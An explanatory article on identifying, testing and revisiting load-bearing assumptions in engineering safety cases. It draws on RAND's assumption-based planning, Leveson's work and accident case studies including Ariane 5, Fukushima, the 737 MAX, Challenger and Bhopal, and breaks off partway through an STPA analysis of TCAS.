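# Load-bearing assumptions in safety cases: how to list them, test them and decide when to test them again

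## What is a load-bearing assumption?

In safety engineering, a load-bearing assumption is a statement that engineers accept without proof and that, if false, would overturn their conclusion that a design is safe enough. For example, an older kind of household gas boiler takes its air from the room it stands in, and it burns cleanly as long as fresh air comes in through a vent in the wall. If a resident feels a draught and tapes over the vent, the boiler may fill the room with carbon monoxide even though every part of it still works. Engineers who judged the boiler safe assumed the vent would stay open, and the resident may not know about this assumption.

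The term comes from building. A load-bearing wall holds up the floor above, so a builder can't take it out the way they could a partition. Most of the assumptions behind a design are like partitions, in that the design would still work if one of them were false. The difficulty is finding the few that the design depends on.

### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK Ministry of Defence uses nearly the same definition in its guidance to project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). Companies in hazardous industries often have to make such a case in writing before they may build or run a design. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents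 between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough. The paper proposes safety cases for the most capable AI systems as well. The burden of proof lies with the developer, so reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims meant to establish an overall claim. The standard is a guide to drawing safety arguments as diagrams, published by SCSC, a British association of safety engineers. For the boiler, the overall claim might be "this boiler will not poison the people in the house". Narrower claims about the burner, the flue and the controls support it, and the evidence for those claims consists of test reports, calculations and inspection records.

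At some point an argument's support runs out and it relies on assumptions, which are statements that the people making the argument take as true without proving them. Adelard, a firm whose software draws safety-case diagrams, describes an assumption as a supporting proposition that has no support of its own in the argument. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, the manual for another drawing tool, defines it as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Because people have to add assumptions to a diagram intentionally, it can show only the ones they know they are making.

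Assumptions are easy to confuse with other entries in a safety file. For a home boiler, carbon monoxide building up in the room is a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. A limit on carbon monoxide in the exhaust is a requirement, something the design must achieve. A laboratory report showing that a sample boiler meets the limit is evidence. The assumption is that the room where the boiler is installed will supply air as freely as the laboratory did. Without that assumption, the report is only weak evidence that the boiler will be safe in the home.

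An assumption can become a requirement or gain supporting evidence. If a landlord's contract obliges tenants to keep the vent clear, "the vent is open" becomes a requirement, which rests on a new assumption that the tenants comply. If an inspector measures the airflow, there is now evidence, but only for the day of the visit. Early in a project, many assumptions stand in for evidence that does not exist yet, such as trial results, and the ASEMS guidance warns that the strength of the safety claim then depends on how realistic those assumptions are. Where evidence will never replace an assumption, the Ministry wants people with direct knowledge of the subject to review and agree it well before they receive the finished report.

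Buhl and colleagues include assumptions in the scope of a safety case, as conditions under which the case holds. In their sketch of a case for an AI system, the developer allows a margin for capability gains after release, including a year's expected gains from better prompting and better surrounding software. Once the system exceeds that margin, the developer must write a new case.

### RAND's assumption-based planning

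Assumption-based planning is one of several methods for finding the assumptions behind a plan. It began as an alternative to the approach the US Army took in the 1980s in an exercise named Army 21, where planners extended current trends to work out how the Army should fight up to 30 years ahead. James Dewar and Morlie Hammer Levin of RAND, an American research institute, started work on the method in 1987, two years before the fall of the Berlin Wall ended many of those trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a full description published by RAND, argued that trends lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain, and that planners do better to start with their existing plan and work out what it assumes about the world. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title records the method's history and revises its vocabulary.

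The 1993 report defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's current plans or operations. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is true and how sure anyone is of it. One of the report's examples, "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", sounds like a fact but rests on indirect measurement, so for planning purposes it is an assumption. Safety engineers need a slightly wider definition, because a belief about the present can also be wrong. For example, the vent may have been blocked on the day the boiler was installed.

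The method has five steps. Dewar and colleagues illustrate them partly with the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, whose planners had developed similar steps through their own scenario work. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to take natural gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic.

The planners begin by identifying the important assumptions. They suppose each one is false, and if the plan would then have to change significantly, the assumption is important. One assumption behind the platform was that the price of natural gas would stay where it had been for nearly ten years. If gas had become cheap, the platform might never have paid for itself, so this assumption was clearly important.

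In the second step they look for vulnerable assumptions. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the planning horizon, the farthest date the plan considers. For example, European countries had informally agreed to open no more than 35 per cent of their gas and oil markets to the Soviet Union. Shell's planners reasoned that a thaw between the Soviet Union and NATO could end the agreement and let in cheap Soviet gas, but they did not predict a thaw. Dewar and colleagues insist on separating what could happen from what will, because analysts who try to say what *will* happen tend to narrow the possibilities to their own best guess.

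The third step is to define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more vulnerable. Shell's planners listed people who might lead a Soviet economic reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Signposts are not always this clear. Participants in a workshop for Army 21 imagined a world in which the United Nations had replaced the US Army as the main keeper of international peace, but they could not find a single event that would mark the change. Each new UN mission would be slight evidence of it, and someone would have to judge when there was enough.

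Shaping actions, the fourth step, are things an organisation does to keep an assumption true or, occasionally, to make it fail if the planners would prefer that. The Shell example is weaker here. It concerns a related assumption, that oil prices would stay high, and the action was research into a cleaner, high-performance petrol that Shell could sell at a better price than its competitors. This research did nothing to keep oil prices high, and it looks at least as much like preparation for a fall. Dewar gives a clearer example in the book. Someone who plans to drive to dinner in an unreliable car can take a shaping action by having a garage look at it beforehand. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car if it breaks down would instead prepare for the assumption to fail.

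Borrowing the neighbour's car is an example of the fifth step, hedging actions. An organisation takes these in advance to limit the damage if an assumption fails. To find them, planners imagine that the assumption has already failed and ask what they would wish they had done. Shell, for example, made an extra effort to reduce the cost of the Troll platform. It also declined to buy other oil companies at the high prices of the late 1970s, and when oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

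Nobody can carry out every action that such an exercise produces, so Dewar and colleagues add a rule for which ones can wait. An action can wait if a signpost will give enough warning to carry it out in time. If no warning is likely, the action can wait only if it would still help if started after the assumption has failed. All other actions are candidates for doing now. They wrote the rule for planners who could often recover from a surprise. In safety work, waiting without a likely warning is much harder to defend, because the first sign that the assumption has failed may be the accident.

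### Load-bearing and vulnerable

The negation test gives some odd-sounding results. One assumption behind the Army's draft doctrine was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces, and it had spent a lot of money and effort preparing to do so. Yet its operations would stay the same if it had to fight a war alone, so the assumption is not important by this test. The assumption "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective" is important, because the doctrine would have serious problems if the weapons were not effective.

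RAND's team and the officers who had drafted the doctrine agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit in the documents and eight implicit. Dewar and colleagues thought that only the implicit assumptions in the sample they printed were arguably important. This is one list and their own judgement, but it should worry anyone who reviews a safety case by reading its assumptions page, because most of what the drafters had written down was not what the doctrine rested on.

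By 2002 Dewar had replaced "important" with "load-bearing". One reason may be that an assumption can concern something very important without the plan depending on it, as the trouble over fighting with allies suggests. The equivalent test in a safety case is to negate the assumption and check whether the claim of safety still follows and whether the people in charge would still make the same decision.

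Whether an assumption is vulnerable is separate from whether it is load-bearing, and depends partly on the period in question. Dewar and colleagues observe that without a planning horizon every assumption is vulnerable, because everything changes eventually. Vulnerability also depends on circumstances that don't affect the load. In Dewar's example, a plan for a dinner for two collapses if the other person cannot come, whoever that person is, but their coming may be very doubtful on a first date and fairly safe to count on for a spouse's birthday.

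There are therefore four combinations, which the boiler can illustrate for a period of, say, ten years.

| Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The vent stays open | Test it, set signposts, take shaping and hedging actions |
| Yes | No | About a fifth of the air is oxygen | Record it; look again if the period or the setting changes |
| No | Yes | The household keeps the thermostat at 20°C | No safety action now; look again if the design changes |
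| No | No | The casing stays white | Leave it off the list |

For the vent, a fixed grille that nobody can close would be a shaping action, and a carbon monoxide alarm would be a hedging action. New, tighter windows would be a signpost, because they block any air that leaked in around the old frames and so make the boiler depend more on the vent.

Assumptions can also move between the rows. If a later model of boiler burned cleanly only at high output, the thermostat setting would become load-bearing, which it is not today. Assumptions can move in the other direction too. In 1987 RAND's team found that the Army's proposed doctrine relied on an unstated assumption that America would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. This was reasonable at the time but far from certain, and the Army changed the doctrine to address it openly. Fifteen years later Dewar judged the assumption more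 secure and somewhat less relevant.

That movement is a problem for a method that people work through once, when a plan is nearly finished. In 2015 John Iley, of the engineering firm Nova Systems, and Cees Bil examined the method in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase* as a way of managing support for ships, aircraft and other equipment that stays in service for decades. They praise its structure but find no continuous review once the planning is over. This criticism is mostly fair. RAND's planners do monitor signposts, and under the 1993 report they are expected to repeat the whole exercise in each planning cycle, but none of the five steps requires anyone to go back to an assumption that had no signpost. Iley and Bil also fault the method for having no explicit step to find the causes of failure, which seems harsh, since planners are supposed to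 record each distinct way an assumption could fail in the second step. They borrow a simpler screen from a risk-management method called ATOM, in which the team asks whether an assumption could prove false and, if so, whether that would affect the project. If both answers are yes, the assumption goes on the list of risks. The assumptions that seem safe stay on file, and the team looks at them again at every risk review.

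### From planning to system safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied RAND's idea to accident prevention. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) proposes that operators monitor the assumptions on which engineers based a system's safety. The aim is to catch both assumptions that were wrong from the start and those that have become wrong since, as when an airspace grows more crowded than the designers of its traffic control system had considered. Leveson keeps much of RAND's vocabulary but changes some of the meanings. Her "leading indicator", a warning that an assumption is broken or dangerously weak, serves the same purpose as RAND's signpost, while she uses "signpost" for changes that people can plan for, such as new construction. For changes that nobody planned, she adds assumption checking,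 in which risk managers keep asking during operation whether the assumptions still hold. This partly supplies the review that Iley and Bil found missing. Her shaping actions include an interlock that makes two events happen in the right order and a drying agent that keeps moisture from corroding a tank; her hedging actions include audits of whether operators still follow the procedures. She counts an evacuation plan as shaping, although RAND's definition would make it a hedge. Like RAND, she judges vulnerability by plausibility rather than calculated probability. Her largest change is to include assumptions about the organisation's own conduct, because operators take shortcuts and switch off safety devices to work faster, and managers under financial pressure let them. RAND's team was mainly interested in a world over which the Army had little or no control.

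## How have assumptions behind safe designs failed?

Shortcuts and financial pressure explain only some failed assumptions. Engineers who follow every procedure can still carry an old assumption into a new design, and a company can learn that an assumption is wrong without telling the person who decides whether to go ahead. The records of five well-known accidents show what people assumed, whether they had written it down and who could have found the mistake in time.

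### Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, an uncrewed European rocket, veered off course, broke up and exploded less than a minute after launch. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began when a number in the guidance software grew too large for the space reserved for it.

The rocket had two identical inertial reference units, one in use and one as a backup. These units use gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out where the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Engineers had taken the design almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4, including a program that aligns the unit while the rocket stands on the launch pad. This program calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The engineers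 assumed horizontal bias would never get that high.

If it did, the unit's computer would shut down, and a restart in flight was not feasible. The backup could not help, because it ran the same software on the same flight. The designers had also assumed that faults would be random hardware faults, in which one unit breaks and the other stays healthy, and had not planned for a design error that would stop both.

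The engineers found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent, and reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Several of the project's partners agreed to this decision. But the code contained no justification for it, and the board concluded that the amount of documentation had "essentially obscured" the assumption from outside reviewers.

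The assumption was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 took a different path early in its flight, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. The alignment program had no use after lift-off, yet it was set to keep running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier rockets, this setting had let the launch team restart quickly after a halt in the last seconds of the countdown, which they had needed to do once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The engine nozzles swung to their extreme positions, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

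The supplier would have found the fault on the ground if it had put a unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals for the planned flight. Nobody ran this test, because the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. Engineers had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. When investigators later ran the software with data from the actual flight, it reproduced the same chain of events.

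The supplier had built to the specification, so the partners who agreed it and the reviewers who approved it were best placed to act. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers review all the flight software, identify every implicit assumption about the values the equipment supplies, and check each one against the equipment's limits.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, assumed that no tsunami at the site would exceed a height it had calculated. A reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down, and the cooling systems need electricity. A high enough flood could knock out the normal and emergency power supplies together, so much of the plant's protection depended on the calculated height being right. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake that the Japanese government's Investigation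 Committee put at magnitude 9.0 caused a tsunami that flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO made the assumption explicit as a formal "evaluation height" and compared new estimates with it. By its own account, it found in 2007 and 2008 that the tsunami heights derived from the work of Fukushima and Ibaraki prefectures did not exceed this height.

People were learning more about the hazard from the sea, though the hazard itself had not changed. In 2002 a government body, the Earthquake Headquarters, published a long-term evaluation of earthquake risk. In April and May 2008 TEPCO made a trial calculation based on it, as a reference for deciding internally how to treat the evaluation. According to a later International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report, as quoted by Business Standard, several analyses carried out between 2007 and 2009 found that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake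 off the coast could send a tsunami of around 15 metres towards the plant, far above TEPCO's figure. TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, felt the question needed further study. TEPCO took no interim measures, and the regulator did not require it to act promptly.

So TEPCO had already done the check needed to reveal the problem about three years before the accident, but it had not decided how to respond to an alarming result that it did not yet believe. Dewar and colleagues' rule for deciding which actions can wait would have helped. An earthquake off the coast gives perhaps an hour's warning of the tsunami, too little time to build a wall or move a generator uphill, and neither would do much good after the flood. TEPCO could have taken some cheaper hedging actions while the studies went on, such as sealing doors and storing spare equipment on high ground.

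TEPCO was the most obvious party to act, and the regulator could have forced it to. Investigators emphasised different causes. The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* lists the earthquake and tsunami as the major direct causes, in combination with other factors that include poor preventive measures. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired a separate inquiry for the Japanese parliament, called the accident "profoundly man-made" and wrote that people could and should have foreseen it, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*. His commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It traced the root causes to how these organisations worked rather than to any individual's competence, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Report*. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, thought Japan had been unprepared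 because it assumed its nuclear plants were safe, as World Nuclear News reported in *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano* (2015). That assumption may help to explain why a 15-metre estimate seemed to call for more study rather than immediate precautions.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which tend to push its nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Boeing assumed that if MCAS did this when it shouldn't, the pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it.

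Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time if MCAS activated unintentionally, and this assumption failed in two crashes that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) helped investigate. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing relied on the assumption when it classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Manufacturers class each hazard by severity before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft, and the class determines the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training.

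Boeing told the NTSB that it had assumed pilots would readily recognise an unintended command, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to reduce the forces on the controls, and would follow the procedures they had memorised. It used them for all its models. The assumptions were consistent with the FAA's guidance, which stated that a pilot would act immediately to reduce such forces.

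Boeing had tested pilots' response to MCAS in a simulator. The test moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, and the pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the controls getting heavier and notice the nose going down. But Boeing did not simulate the faults that might activate MCAS, such as a false reading from the sensor that measures the wing's angle to the air. Such a reading also sets off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column, and warnings that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator therefore did not have to recognise the stabiliser problem while several alarms were going off, as pilots in the air would.

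The assumption was therefore false from the start, at least for this kind of fault. On 29 October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high compared with the one on the other side. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few commands, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than its counterpart, and 157 people died.

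A different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They countered several commands before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand until they landed. They recovered, but without the immediate response that Boeing had assumed.

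A simulator session that began with a false sensor reading, with all the resulting alarms, could have shown this before the plane carried passengers. Boeing could have run one, and the FAA could have asked for it. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that the methods for validating assumptions about human responses needed improvement. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual that gave more detail on the signs of a false reading and how to respond. Pilots still had to diagnose the problem themselves, and the Ethiopian crash came four months later.

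The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that manufacturers consider how all possible alerts affect pilots and that the FAA develop better ways to validate assumptions about pilot response. The findings were preliminary, and the NTSB stressed in its announcement that it had not analysed what the pilots did. The design itself also had weaknesses, and a better one would have relied less on the pilots. The FAA (2022) later listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as separate safety issues.

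### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas escaped through a joint in its right booster rocket. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings. NASA and Thiokol assumed that if the primary ring failed, the secondary ring would hold. If both failed, the leaking gas could burn through the casing and destroy the shuttle.

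In November 1980, NASA recorded the assumption that the joint had a backup seal by listing it as a critical item in category 1R, where the R stands for redundancy. But its engineers wrote in the same entry that they could not verify that the secondary ring provided this redundancy once the pressure reached about 40 per cent of the expected maximum.

The reason for that doubt had emerged three years earlier. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that pressure would close the gap between the metal parts of the joint, but a test in 1977 showed that the parts bent away from each other. The two rings were not independent, because this movement could weaken both. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, judged it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. He drafted memos in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief, John Miller, signed. The first warned of "catastrophic failure".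 The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

Managers at Marshall accepted the point only in 1982, after further tests. That December they changed the joint's category from 1R to 1, which meant that the failure of one seal could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules did not allow this for such a part, so it granted a waiver in March 1983. Many managers still believed that the second seal would work as a backup. Glynn Lunney, who took part in approving the waiver, told the Presidential Commission that he had expected two working seals except when the parts of a joint fit badly. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still carried the old 1R label long afterwards.

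Another warning came in February 1984, when hot gas damaged rings on a flight. Thiokol calculated that the gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5 per cent. On a flight in April 1985, a primary ring in a different type of joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed.

Thiokol also tested how well the rubber followed the metal as the gap opened. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight, the secondary ring had well under a second to seal.

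In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, meant to prevent launches until engineers had resolved the problem or could justify flying with it. He then waived it for six launches in a row. NASA's two highest levels of shuttle management apparently did not know that the constraint existed. Five days before the *Challenger* launch, staff marked the problem as closed in the tracking system, which Mulloy later called an error. As a result, the constraint did not come up as an open item at the final reviews.

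Tests had therefore disproved the assumption long before the accident. Managers could also have checked the effect of temperature using only the flight records. On the night before the launch, they looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings and saw nothing irregular. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above and on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F (−1°C).

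Mulloy could have enforced his own constraint. Thiokol's managers could have acted on a July 1985 memo in which their engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that they might lose a flight. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the seal was not redundant. Thiokol and Marshall did tell officials at NASA headquarters in August 1985 that the secondary ring might not seal, but they also said it was safe to keep flying. The Presidential Commission thought this briefing was detailed enough that NASA should have fixed the problem before the next flight.

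### Bhopal, 1984

Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid used in making pesticides. The safety of people living nearby depended on the assumption that several safeguards would be working at any given time. A refrigeration unit was supposed to keep the liquid cool, and an alarm would sound if it got too warm. If gas escaped, a scrubber would neutralise it or a flare tower would burn it. In December 1984 a large cloud of gas escaped and killed thousands of people.

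Part of this assumption was written in the operating manual, which required the refrigeration unit to run and the tanks to be no more than half full. But the manual could not ensure that people would follow these rules when the plant was losing money.

Leveson describes how they stopped doing so. Union Carbide ordered cost cuts without considering their effect on safety. Someone turned off the refrigeration unit, most likely to save money, and staff raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. Presumably the alarm would otherwise have sounded constantly, but the change also removed its early warning. Managers cut back maintenance and training, and nobody filled in for workers in critical jobs who called in sick.

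Auditors found most of these problems two years before the accident. They noted that many safety devices, including alarms, the scrubber and the flare tower, were inadequate or did not work, and they identified most of the specific practices that later led directly to the accident. A similar accident the year before had killed one person. Union Carbide's managers had both warnings but did not make sure that anyone fixed the problems. Leveson tells the story briefly to illustrate her view that organisations drift towards accidents, so her account carries less weight than an investigator's findings would, but the audit is still strong evidence that an inspection could reveal the problems.

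### Five ways an assumption fails

Each accident illustrates a different way for an assumption to fail, and a different check would have been useful in each case.

| How the assumption fails | Main example | What could reveal it in time |
|---|---|---|
| It is false from the start | Pilots would respond at once to unintended MCAS commands | A realistic test before approval |
| It becomes false after reuse | Horizontal bias would stay within the limit on Ariane 5 | A comparison of the old and new operating conditions |
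| New knowledge overtakes it | No tsunami would exceed TEPCO's evaluation height | A review of new research, with a deadline for acting on it |
| It erodes in operation | Bhopal's safeguards would be working | Inspections, with someone responsible for repairs |
| Someone disproves it, but the news does not reach the decision maker | The secondary O-ring would seal if the primary one failed | A rule that test results go directly to whoever approves the launch |

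Most of the accidents fit more than one row. The O-ring assumption was false from the start, and it belongs in the last row because NASA had years to find this out and act on it. Boeing's assumption was partly a case of reuse, since the company applied the same beliefs about pilots to every model.

Probably only two of the assumptions had ever been true. Horizontal bias stayed within its limit on Ariane 4, and Bhopal's safeguards presumably worked at some point. The other three assumptions were wrong without any change in the aircraft, the booster or the sea. People who monitor a design only for changes may catch an assumption that reuse or poor maintenance has made false, but they will probably miss one that was never true. To find that kind, someone has to question the original evidence.

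Writing the assumptions down also helped little. TEPCO had recorded its assumption in its evaluation height, Boeing in its list, NASA in its 1R label and Union Carbide in its manual. Only the Ariane assumption was hard to find, and even there the partners had knowingly agreed to it. In the other four cases, people could have looked up what they were relying on, but they lacked a realistic test of it or someone who had to act when the evidence suggested it was wrong.

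### The effect of hindsight

The assumption that mattered is easy to pick out after an accident, but beforehand it is one of many. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that reviewers on a project of that size deal with thousands of problems and that this type of software error is not easy to detect. Three variables were unprotected, and only one of them led to the loss of the rocket. Leveson likewise argues that major accidents always have warning signs beforehand, but that people often take them for noise at the time.

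The evidence at Fukushima was mixed too, because TEPCO had two reassuring estimates alongside the alarming one. The analyses that produced the 15-metre figure also considered an earthquake of magnitude 8.3, and the 2011 earthquake released roughly 11 times as much energy. Nobody had predicted it, but TEPCO needed only a plausible event to see that its assumption was vulnerable.

The choice of cases also introduces bias. These accidents are famous because an assumption failed, and there is no matching list of designs whose equally doubtful assumptions held. The five disasters can show how assumptions fail, but not how often a memo like Miller's or an audit like the one at Bhopal is followed by a disaster.

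The *Challenger* disaster is harder to excuse as a failure visible only in hindsight, because engineers had identified the critical assumption and objected to it in writing. Their managers could answer that none of the 24 earlier flights had ended in disaster. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged O-rings, managers concluded that the next flight would be less risky, although the joint was no stronger.

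## How are the assumptions found and written down?

Before an accident, nobody knows which assumption will matter, so engineers have to search for all the ones that might. They can read the design documents, ask what must be true for each claim to follow, work back from possible accidents, list the limits that the designers admit, and imagine that the system has already failed. Each method turns up assumptions that the others tend to miss.

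The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is a good design to practise on, because Leveson took part in its certification and wrote down the assumptions behind it. TCAS is a cockpit device that picks up signals from nearby aircraft's transponders, the radios that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. If another aircraft may come too close, the pilots first get a traffic advisory, which shows them where it is. If the danger grows, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two devices coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS is a backup to air traffic controllers and the pilots' lookout.

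### Reading the design documents

The simplest way to find assumptions is to read the requirements and ask where each number came from. For example, TCAS must protect any two aircraft that approach each other horizontally at up to 1,200 knots (about 2,200 km/h) and vertically at up to 10,000 feet a minute. These limits come from an assumption that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots and climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute, so two of them could approach each other at twice those rates. If a manufacturer introduced an airliner that flew at 700 knots, the requirement would no longer cover every encounter. The Flight Safety Foundation gives the same limits in an article about Version 7.1, a later update, so engineers were still relying on this assumption then.

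TCAS must also work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The designers assumed that traffic might become this dense by 1990 and would get no denser over the next 20 years. Many TCAS calculations depend on this assumption. It is easier to manage than most because it has an end date. Anyone relying on it after about 2010 needed a new forecast.

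Assumptions in ordinary prose are harder to spot. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking at what an organisation says it will do and asking what must be true for that to be the right choice. This works best when the organisation has chosen one option over another. If a safety case says that an alarm will sound only at the controller's desk, a reader can infer the assumption that someone will always be sitting there. A promise to use high-quality alarms reveals much less, because nobody would plan to use bad ones.

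A missing contingency plan can also be a sign of an unstated assumption. The Army's doctrine documents did not discuss what to do if its long-range weapons were ineffective, and RAND's team argued partly from this that the doctrine assumed they would be effective. The team also interviewed the people who had drafted the doctrine. Speeches, earlier studies and remarks at meetings can help too.

People sometimes leave an assumption out on purpose. Dewar and colleagues call these assumptions suppressed, and give the example that the Army would still exist as a separate organisation in 15 years. Presumably few people drafting Army doctrine wanted to raise the question. A company may be just as reluctant to write that its safety case depends on the maintenance budget not being cut. Dewar and colleagues don't insist on publishing such assumptions, but they recommend reviewing them from time to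 time, in private if necessary.

Reading a project's documents is a poor way to find beliefs that everyone on the project shares, because nobody felt a need to write them down. Dewar and colleagues think the most dangerous assumptions are judgements that an organisation has come to treat as facts.

### Asking what each claim needs

In a second search, engineers suppose that all the evidence for a claim is correct and ask how the claim could still be false. Each answer points to an assumption.

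Suppose the claim is that a resolution advisory will keep two aircraft apart, and the evidence is a calculation showing that a climb of 1,500 feet a minute gives enough distance. The calculation could be right and the aircraft could still collide if the pilot responded late or the other crew did something unexpected. TCAS relies on assumptions about both. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry into a collision between two aircraft with TCAS, the designers assumed that pilots would begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. At high altitude the advisory comes about 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet, so a slow start uses up a good part of that time. Leveson's list includes the other assumption, that the approaching aircraft will not manoeuvre so abruptly that the escape manoeuvre fails.

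The search for assumptions could go on forever. The assumption that a pilot responds within five seconds depends on the pilot being awake, in the right seat and able to hear the advisory, and each of those conditions depends on others. A sensible place to stop is a statement that someone could check directly.

The search also covers only the claims people have thought to make. If nobody claims that TCAS will not distract pilots during take-off, nobody will ask what that claim depends on.

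### Working back from hazards with STPA

Engineers can find what the claims leave out by starting from the accidents they want to prevent. Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this. Analysts using older methods mostly look for parts that could break, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as intended.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a car rental company in Washington State that installed anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry and switched off their engines, the ferry's movement set off the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of any car had failed. The company had in effect assumed that only a thief would move a car with its engine off.

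Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as a mid-air collision, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that TCAS contributes to two aircraft coming closer than the minimum separation, and another is that it contributes to a pilot losing control. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. In the TCAS diagram, the pilots control the aircraft and take instructions from TCAS, the ground controller and their airline.

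The analysts check whether each command in the diagram could be unsafe in any of four ways. They then work out how that could happen and what is supposed to prevent it. Many of the assumptions appear at this step.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for TCAS | Assumption behind the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it, or nobody follows it | The pilots get no advisory about an aircraft without a working transponder | All aircraft have working transponders |
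| Someone or something gives it when it is dangerous | A resolution advisory distracts a pilot during take-off | Pilots suppress resolution advisories at such times, and only then |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A pilot starts to climb ten seconds after the advisory | Pilots respond within five seconds |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A pilot keeps climbing after the danger has passed | Pilots return promptly to their assigned flight path |

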